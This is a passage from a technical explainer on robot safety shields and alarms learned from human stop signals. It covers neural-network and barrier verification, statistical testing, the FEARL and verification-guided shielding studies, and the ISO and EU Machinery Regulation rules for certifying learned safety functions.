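The guarantee assumes that new errors come from the same distribution as the recorded ones. The policy, the starting conditions, the robot's dynamics and the person's standard of safety therefore all have to stay the same, or at least produce the same mix of errors. If d is the total variation distance between the old and new distributions of errors, the share that the alarm catches is at least

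```
1 − ε − N/(N + 1) × (2d − d²)
```

The inequality is reversed in the printed theorem, but the proof supports this version. With 25 errors, a 5% miss rate and d = 0.25, the guaranteed share falls from 95% to 53%.

Feldman and colleagues tested this with a simulated drone that could collide with obstacles on either side of a room. When all the recorded errors came from one side, the alarm missed many more errors as collisions on the other side became common. When a quarter of the recorded errors came from the other side, the miss rate stayed near 5% for every mix they tried. Recording every kind of failure seems to matter more than recording each in the right proportion.

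### Why an alarm does not guarantee an escape

Feldman and colleagues also used the alarm to trigger a backup controller. Their drone plans several steps ahead, so the program can check the planned states before the drone reaches them. If a planned state lies in the danger zone, the backup controller steers the drone towards the nearest recorded safe flight.

In 50 simulated runs with a permitted miss rate of 10%, this reduced the collision rate from 52% to 14%. If every alert had led to a safe recovery, the expected rate would have been at most 0.1 × 52%, or about 5%. The rate came closer to this limit in a larger set of repeated tests, but the researchers call the limit only a "heuristic" guarantee. The theorem limits missed alerts but does not show that the backup controller can reach the safe path in time or that no unknown obstacle lies on the way there.

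The backup controller can also take the drone into states that the original policy never visited, where the recorded errors are a poor guide to the danger. Simply forbidding the drone to enter the danger zone makes this problem worse. In the simulation, the drone still collided in 32% of runs under this rule, mostly at the corners of obstacles. Because the rule keeps the drone out of the zone, these new errors all occur outside it, and an alarm based on the zone would miss them.

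Model predictive shielding avoids this gap by simulating the backup controller's whole recovery before accepting an action. But that simulation has to include the obstacles, and Feldman and colleagues use stop signals because they lack a complete description of the danger.

The researchers flew the real drone 30 times, five times on each of six routes. It flew higher above a table and avoided going through a ladder, as the person labelling the simulated flights had wanted. The danger score generally stayed below the threshold but rose sharply in one flight. The researchers compared the method with the original policy only in simulation, and they do not report a failure rate for the real flights. The experiment shows that the method can run on a real drone, but not that it achieves the intended 5% error rate.

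### What a stop signal measures

The alarm's guarantee covers runs that the labeller would stop, which are not necessarily the runs that would cause harm. Suppose the permitted miss rate is 5%, and of every 100 flights that the labeller would stop, five would have ended in a collision and the other 95 only looked too risky. The alarm may miss five of the 100, and the guarantee would still hold if those five were the collisions.

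The theorem also does not cover accidents that the labeller would not recognise in time. For example, someone watching an ordinary video of the pan of hot wax described earlier could not tell when to stop the robot. Automatic labels, such as collisions in a simulator, make the stop signals match the harm, but only for harms that the simulator models correctly.

People also disagree about when to stop. Poletti, Testolin and Tschiatschek (2023), in *Learning Constraints From Human Stop-Feedback in Reinforcement Learning*, showed 100 volunteers nine videos of a simulated robot moving among hazards. The volunteers stopped it at different times. The researchers model the probability of a stop as

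```
1 − exp(−α × expected total of γᵗ × danger t steps ahead)
```

A larger α or γ describes a more cautious person. Suppose a robot is ten steps from a hazard with a danger value of 1, and α is 1. There is about a 10% chance that a person with a γ of 0.8 would stop the robot, and about a 56% chance if γ is 0.98. In three of the four videos for which Poletti and colleagues show results, the model came close to the typical human stopping time for at least one value of γ.

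The guarantee about labels can still hold despite such disagreement. If the same mix of people would judge the robot in future, their pooled errors still come from one distribution, and the overall miss rate stays within the limit. But the limit may not hold for each person. If one labeller flagged 90% of the recorded errors and another flagged the other 10%, an alarm with a 10% miss rate could miss every error the second labeller flags. If a labeller becomes stricter over time, the old errors no longer represent the new ones, and even the overall guarantee fails.

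Feldman and colleagues suggest building a separate danger zone for each labeller and testing whether it covers the expected share of the other's errors. If it does, the program can pool the data. Otherwise, the program can sound the alarm in either zone, which keeps the guarantee for both labellers but causes more false alarms.

Preventing physical harm depends more on people stopping the robot early enough than on their agreeing about when to stop it. Two labellers who both wait until a drone is 20 centimetres from a wall are consistent, but an alarm trained on their signals may sound too late for the drone to stop. Feldman and colleagues note that the program can instead label a state several steps before the failure, but an engineer still has to work out the number of steps from the drone's stopping distance.

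## How policies, shields and robots are verified and certified

Verification is a mathematical or statistical check that a component meets its specification. Certification is a judgement, under a standard or a law, that a product is acceptably safe. A proof about a shield can support that judgement but cannot replace it, because a certifier must also consider the sensors, brakes, the computer that runs the shield and the people who use the robot.

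Engineers have five main ways to verify a policy or a shield, and each leaves something unchecked.

| Method | What it checks | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Model checking | Every run of a finite model | Events missing from the model |
| Theorem proving | Equations of motion, for all values within stated limits | Whether the real robot follows the equations |
| Neural-network verification | A network's outputs for a whole range of inputs | What happens after the robot acts |
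| Solver check of a barrier | The barrier conditions at every state in a region | Errors in the motion model |
| Statistical testing | How often the complete system fails | Conditions that nobody tested |

### Exhaustive checks and proofs

Model checking resembles computing a shield, except that a policy has already fixed the robot's choices, so the model checker only has to consider what the environment might do. Suppose a policy for the 100-litre water tank opens the valve at 10 litres and closes it at 99. A model checker would find a run where the level rises from 98 to 100 litres in one second and the tank overflows. If the policy closes the valve at 97 litres instead, the level never exceeds 98, and the checker confirms that no run breaks the rule.

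If the model includes probabilities, the checker calculates the policy's risk with the same recursion as probabilistic shields, but uses the policy's action in each state instead of the safest one.

The policy can be a neural network, since the program can run the network once for each of the tank's roughly 600 states. This stops working when the input is an image, because even if every pixel is either black or white, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible images of 100 × 100 pixels.

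Theorem proving works with equations instead of lists of states. Suppose a robot is d metres from a wall, moves at speed v and brakes with deceleration b. While it brakes, the gap d and the remaining stopping distance v²/(2b) both shrink at the rate v, so the difference between them stays constant. If the gap is at least as large as the stopping distance when braking starts, the robot therefore stops before the wall. A theorem prover is a program that checks every step of such an argument.

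This single proof covers every speed and braking strength. The parametric safety proofs of Feng and colleagues likewise cover a whole family of models.

### Bounds on a network's output

*Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Corsi, Amir and colleagues, 2024) defines neural-network verification as checking whether any input in a given set makes the network produce an output specified as unwanted. If none does, the network avoids such outputs on the whole set, including on inputs that were never tested. The problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly as networks grow.

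One common technique, bound propagation, calculates the range of values that each neuron can take, layer by layer. Suppose a small network receives the gap to an obstacle, x, in metres and outputs a speed, y, in metres per second. It has two hidden neurons:

```
h₁ = max(0, 2x)
h₂ = max(0, 2x − 1)
y  = h₁ − h₂
```

An engineer wants to prove that y never exceeds 1.5 m/s when the gap is between 0 and 1 metre. Over that range, h₁ lies between 0 and 2, and h₂ lies between 0 and 1. These ranges allow a difference of up to 2 − 0 = 2, which exceeds 1.5, so the proof fails. The program then splits the range and tries again.

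| Gap x | Range of h₁ | Range of h₂ | Bounds on y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 1 | −1 to 2 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 1 to 1.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 1.5 to 2 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 1.5 |

The three smaller ranges cover all the gaps, and y stays at or below 1.5 in each, so the proof is complete. The first attempt failed because it combined the highest h₁ with the lowest h₂, which never occur at the same gap. The true maximum of y is 1 m/s. A tool that keeps the formulas as well as the ranges would find this maximum directly, since y = 2x − (2x − 1) = 1 for every gap above 0.5 metres.

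The result covers a single network output, not the motion that follows. With the brakes and 0.1-second delay of the earlier wall robot, stopping from 1.5 m/s takes 0.43 metres, so a limit of 1.5 m/s would not protect a robot that is 0.2 metres from an obstacle. Someone has to derive the right speed limit for each distance from a model of the robot's motion before a verifier can check the network against it.

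### Searching for a flaw in a learned barrier

Some shields rely on a control barrier function, h, learned by a neural network. The function must be negative at every failure state, and wherever it is zero or more, some command within the actuator limits must satisfy ḣ ≥ −αh. Testing these conditions at a million states leaves the states in between unchecked, but a solver can search a whole region for a violation.

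Suppose training has produced h = d − 0.1v² for the wall robot, which can brake at 4 m/s² (ignoring the delay). Under full braking, h changes at the rate −v + 0.8v = −0.2v. When the robot is moving at 2 m/s with a gap of 0.4 metres, h is zero and falls by 0.4 per second even under full braking. No command satisfies the condition, so the solver returns this state as a counterexample. The robot would hit the wall, because it needs 0.5 metres to stop.

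The training program can add the counterexample to its data and try again. If it arrives at h = d − 0.125v², full braking keeps h constant, and the solver finds no counterexample. With a real learned barrier, the solver must handle the network's slope and the equations of motion together, which is harder than bounding an output. Some solvers work to a small numerical tolerance and may report false counterexamples. These lengthen training but do not make an invalid barrier pass the check.

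### What 300 clean trials show

Statistical testing needs no access to the network or the equations. Engineers run the complete robot and count failures. If the robot fails with probability p in each trial, the chance that n independent trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1% and n = 300,

```
0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049
```

A robot that fails in at least 1% of trials would pass 300 in a row less than 5% of the time, so 300 trials without a failure support a failure rate below 1% with 95% confidence. The exact minimum is 299 trials. Statistical model predictive shielding applies the same calculation to simulated recoveries.

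Showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below p takes about 3/p trials without a failure. That means about 3,000 trials for a rate of 0.1% and about 300,000 for one in 100,000. For a rate of 1%, engineers need 299 trials if none fail and 473 if one does.

The result applies only to the conditions tested. Runs on a dry floor provide no evidence about a wet one, and runs in the same corridor at the same hour may not be independent. If the developers retrain the policy, they have to repeat the trials. Selecting a policy by its test record also weakens the evidence. A policy that fails 2% of the time has a 13% chance of passing 100 trials, so if a laboratory trained 250 such policies, about 33 would have perfect records.

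In 2024, Corsi and colleagues showed that testing can miss unsafe behaviour. They trained more than 250 policies on each of two simulated navigation tasks. In the simpler task, Particle World, the five best policies reached the target about 95% of the time and had no collisions in 100 random trials. However, a verifier found inputs that would make each of the five drive into a wall. None of the hundreds of policies they analysed was safe for every input.

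These findings are compatible. One hundred trials without a collision support only a collision rate below about 3%, and in a separate measurement the same five policies collided between 0.21% and 0.62% of the time. The verifier proved that dangerous inputs exist but did not measure how often the robot would encounter them.

### Running the shield only where the proof fails

A verifier can reject a network, but supplying a safe action takes a shield, which usually has to check every step. Corsi and colleagues combined the two in 2024 in a method called verification-guided shielding. Before deployment, a verifier proves that the policy is safe in certain regions of its input space. At runtime, the shield checks the policy's actions only outside those regions.

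The preparation works as follows:

1. A program called ε-ProVe splits the input space into boxes and samples points in each. It provisionally accepts a box if it finds no unsafe output there, and otherwise splits the box again or marks it as unsafe.
2. An exact verifier, Marabou, checks the accepted boxes and moves any that contain a counterexample to the unsafe list.
3. A clustering program merges the unsafe boxes, since there were about 60,000 of them in Particle World and searching the list at every step would take too long. A merged box may include some safe inputs, which only makes the shield run more often.
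4. Another program can compress the list into a logical formula, although the researchers left this step out of their speed tests because it made the lookup slightly slower.

The exact check took 1.4 to 2.3 hours per policy on a computing cluster. In Particle World, the guided shield then ran in 29% to 45% of steps instead of all of them. A run took 31 to 40 times as long with a full shield as with no shield, and 13 to 22 times as long with the guided shield. The researchers gave the shield 1,000 temporal-logic formulas to check, so the relative saving of 41% to 65% is more informative than the absolute slowdown.

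The second task was navigation without a map, where the guided shield ran in between 1% and 62% of steps, depending on the policy. The researchers skipped the exact check for this task to save time, so the guarantee was only probabilistic.

### Verifying a small part of a foundation-model policy

Current robot policies often build on foundation models, large networks pretrained on text and images, which are far too big for these verifiers. Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026), in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, avoid this problem by splitting the policy in two. In their system, FEARL, a large controller condenses the camera image and the instruction into a short list of numbers between −1 and 1. A small safety module uses this list and simple measurements, such as laser distances or the robot's position, to choose the action.

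The safety module has two layers of 32 neurons, with about 1,900 parameters for one indoor task. The verifier checks only this module, and it checks each safety rule for every input the controller could send. The proof therefore still holds if the controller mistakes a chair for a doorway. This helps under distribution shift, because unfamiliar images can affect only the controller's output, which the proof treats as arbitrary.

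The researchers tested FEARL in three simulated settings: a flat playground, indoor navigation with a wheeled Stretch robot, and outdoor navigation with a Unitree Go2. They tried two controllers indoors, one custom-built and one based on SmolVLA, an existing vision-language-action model. Certified volume is the share of the module's input space that the verifier accepted, and the override rate is the share of steps in which the shield replaced the action.

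| Task | Certified volume | Override rate | Success without shield | Success with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | 99.4% | 0.09% | 100% | 100% |
| Indoor, custom controller | 78.9% | 0.12% | 73.1% | 71.3% |
| Indoor, SmolVLA | 91.2% | 1.13% | 80.1% | 68.2% |
| Outdoor | 82.7% | 0.74% | 89.6% | 87.2% |

The shielded policies had no safety violations. Without the shield, 1.3% to 2.7% of navigation runs had a violation. Verification took less than a minute for the playground and up to 55 minutes for the outdoor task.

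The guarantee is weaker than the exact one in Particle World because FEARL relies on ε-ProVe's sampling. With 99.99% confidence, at most 0.5% of the certified volume is unsafe. But the shield is off throughout that volume, and a robot could spend much more than 0.5% of its time in the unsafe part. The published bound on violations therefore multiplies the 0.5% by a factor that measures how concentrated the robot's visits are. Nobody can calculate that factor without knowing where the robot will go.

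### Why certified volume does not predict the override rate

In the table, the SmolVLA policy has more certified volume than the other two navigation policies and also the highest override rate. The reason is that volume counts all inputs equally, while overrides depend on which inputs the robot meets:

```
override rate = (share of steps in the uncertified region)
              × (share of those steps with an unsafe proposal)
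```

A policy with less uncertified input space can still have a higher override rate. Suppose 20% of one policy's input space is uncertified, but the robot spends only 1% of its time there and proposes an unsafe action in 10% of those steps. The override rate is 0.1%. A second policy has only 10% uncertified, but its robot works close to furniture and spends 20% of its time in that region. If 5% of its proposals there are unsafe, the override rate is 1%, ten times the first policy's.

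Certified volume is a particularly poor measure of safety when a robot has many sensors. The indoor robot measures 11 distances of up to 3 metres. If all combinations of readings count equally, about 69% include at least one obstacle within 0.3 metres, because the chance that all 11 readings exceed that distance is 0.9¹¹, or 31%. Many of these combinations mix near and far readings in ways that no ordinary room would produce. A policy can gain certified volume by handling them well without becoming safer in a corridor.

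Corsi and colleagues prove that the share of steps in the uncertified region is at most that region's volume times the concentration factor. If the indoor robot with the custom controller visited all inputs equally, the factor would be 1 and the limit 21%. If the robot divided its time evenly over 1% of the input space, the factor would be 100 and the limit would exceed 100%, so the limit would rule out nothing.

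Override rates are also an unreliable guide to lost performance. The shield replaced only 1.13% of the SmolVLA policy's actions, but success fell by 12 percentage points. An override can matter much more near an obstacle, where it may decide whether the robot gets past, than in open space.

On a physical Stretch robot, FEARL had no collisions in 18 runs with the shield and collided in 28% of runs without it, with a success rate of 61% in both cases. The difference in collisions is unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.05), though 18 runs without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of up to 15%. For this robot, the researchers cut the number of sample points from 3,500 to 100 and report 97.6% confidence in the same 0.5% limit. If a box is approved because 100 sampled points were safe, the formula for failure-free trials gives only 39% confidence, so this certificate may be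 weaker than they report.

The rules FEARL can verify are also simple. The indoor robot moves at most about 6 centimetres per action, so checking one step ahead is usually enough. The researchers note that FEARL does not cover rules that depend on understanding the scene, such as not placing a glass near the edge of a table.

### Why a separate shield is easier to certify

Aviation has a standard for this arrangement. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) describes how a drone can use a function that nobody has developed to normal aerospace standards, such as a neural network. Four trusted components surround the untrusted function:

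- An input manager checks incoming data for consistency.
- A safety monitor compares the aircraft's behaviour with limits set during design.
- A recovery function provides a safe alternative, like the backup controller of a shield.
- A switch determines which output reaches the aircraft.

The designers have to provide evidence for these four components, with rigour that depends on how serious a failure would be. They do not have to provide the same evidence for the neural network. The system covers only conditions in which the monitor can detect the danger and the recovery function can deal with it. One of the standard's worked examples is automatic ground collision avoidance, the kind of system that saved the F-16 pilot.

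Certifying the neural network itself would be much harder. Conventional certification traces each requirement to the part of the software that implements it, and no particular weight in a network implements "do not hit people". A braking rule may take up one page of code, and an inspector can compare it with measured stopping distances. According to ASTM, a company can also update the untrusted function after certification with few changes to the approval, which is a commercial advantage.

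The 2021 edition is still active, but it was written for drones and describes an architecture rather than a certificate. It also leaves out the integration of hardware and software, and even a mathematically perfect shield provides no protection if its computer freezes. The discipline of functional safety deals with such faults, for example by making the robot stop when the shield's signal is lost.

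The advantage also depends on the shield being simple. In ASTM's architecture, the monitor must not rely directly on data from an untrusted source. A filter that evaluates safety with a learned world model, like the one for the bag of sweets, puts a large neural network inside the component that is supposed to be easy to inspect.

### Robots in factories and homes

The main standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218. The current edition of its first part, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), replaced the 2011 edition in February 2025. It clarifies the functional-safety requirements, divides robots into two classes for this purpose, and adds cybersecurity requirements and a test of the maximum force that a robot in the lower class can exert. Other sections cover monitoring speed, limiting stopping time and distance, and keeping robots apart from people. An annex explains how to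 measure stopping time and distance, which a shield's braking model needs.

The first part of the standard covers the robot alone, and the second covers the complete installation. The standard no longer uses the term "collaborative robot", on the grounds that only an application can be collaborative. An arm that is harmless holding a sponge can be dangerous holding a knife, and a shield verified on a model without the knife may not prevent that danger.

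ISO 10218 applies to workplaces that exclude the public. Its exceptions include service robots, healthcare robots and consumer products, so it would not cover the salad-making robot in the KTH study. That kind of robot falls under ISO 13482, whose 2014 edition covers personal care robots, including mobile servants.

### Machine learning under the EU Machinery Regulation

Standards are usually voluntary, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, is legally binding. It applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. Software counts as a safety component under the regulation if it performs a safety function and is sold separately. The regulation excludes household appliances that fall under the EU's rules for low-voltage or radio equipment, probably including many robot vacuum cleaners.

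The manufacturer's route to approval depends on how the safety function works.

| Safety function | How the manufacturer can obtain approval |
|---|---|
| Uses machine learning and has "self-evolving behaviour" | An independent body has to take part in the assessment |
| Separately sold logic unit or person detector without such behaviour | The manufacturer can assess it alone if harmonised standards cover all the relevant requirements and it follows them |
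| Part of a machine in no listed category | The manufacturer assesses the machine alone |

Harmonised standards are European standards that the EU has accepted as a way to show compliance. The European Parliament's summary, *Regulation on machinery products*, confirms that outside assessment is compulsory for the learned category.

This favours separating the policy from the shield. If a fixed shield performs the whole safety function, a learned policy that only carries out the task arguably does not belong to the learned category. But if the shield uses a neural network to detect people, that network helps perform the safety function, and the manufacturer may need an outside assessor for it.

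The answer depends on the meaning of "self-evolving", which is not in the Regulation's list of definitions. Intertek, which sells testing and certification services, argues in *Self-Evolving Behaviour in Machinery* that the term may include models trained before sale if they adapt during operation. It is less clear whether a network with fixed weights would count.

The rules are still changing. In July 2026 the European Union decided that the AI Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems would not apply directly to machinery. Instead, the European Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an explainer by the French occupational-risk organisation EUROGIP, notes that no harmonised standards on AI exist under the Regulation yet. Until they do, manufacturers can use the standards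 developed for the AI Act, and the existing safety requirements apply.

### Shields that learn or accept users' rules

A shield that changes after sale is harder to certify because the assessor cannot inspect its final form. The Machinery Regulation requires the manufacturer to set the limits of each safety function in the risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may then change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even during a learning phase. "Operator" includes anyone who operates, adjusts or cleans the machine.

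The action-refinement shield from the KTH study would have difficulty meeting this requirement because it does not check where a helper's suggestion leads. A shield tuned to people's ratings would also have difficulty if it had no fixed minimum distance.

A manufacturer can avoid the problem by certifying a range instead of a single setting. Suppose the robot needs 0.7 metres to stop. The manufacturer could prove that the shield is safe for every distance setting from 0.7 to 3 metres, and let users choose within that range. The assessor then has to check the proof and the lock that prevents settings below 0.7 metres, but not each user's choice.

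New rules given in everyday language need a further check, because even a rule that only adds a restriction can trap a robot or make it stop in front of a fire exit. The fixed part of the shield should accept a new rule only if the robot can obey it from its current state without breaking a certified rule. The risk assessment also has to consider where the robot might stop.

The same question applies to the limits of shields that learn from data. Feng and colleagues' method fits the certified-range approach fairly well, since an assessor could examine the proof, the initial limits and the procedure that narrows them. Adaptive Shielding is harder to defend because its guarantee covers only a long-run average. Both might still count as self-evolving, in which case an outside body would have to take part.

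According to the recitals published by the Council of the European Union (2023), a manufacturer's risk assessment must cover the software updates and changes in behaviour that the manufacturer foresees at the time of sale. Anyone who later makes an unforeseen change that creates a new hazard and requires significant new protective measures must carry out a new assessment. This could apply to a company that replaces a robot's fixed shield with a learned one.

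The Regulation also requires machines to keep a log of safety-software versions and interventions for five years. Machines with self-evolving behaviour must also keep data on their safety-related decisions for one year. For a shield, these data would naturally include each override, the sensor readings behind it and the rule in force at the time. After an accident, an investigator could use these records to find out whether the shield had enforced the wrong rule or received the wrong measurements.
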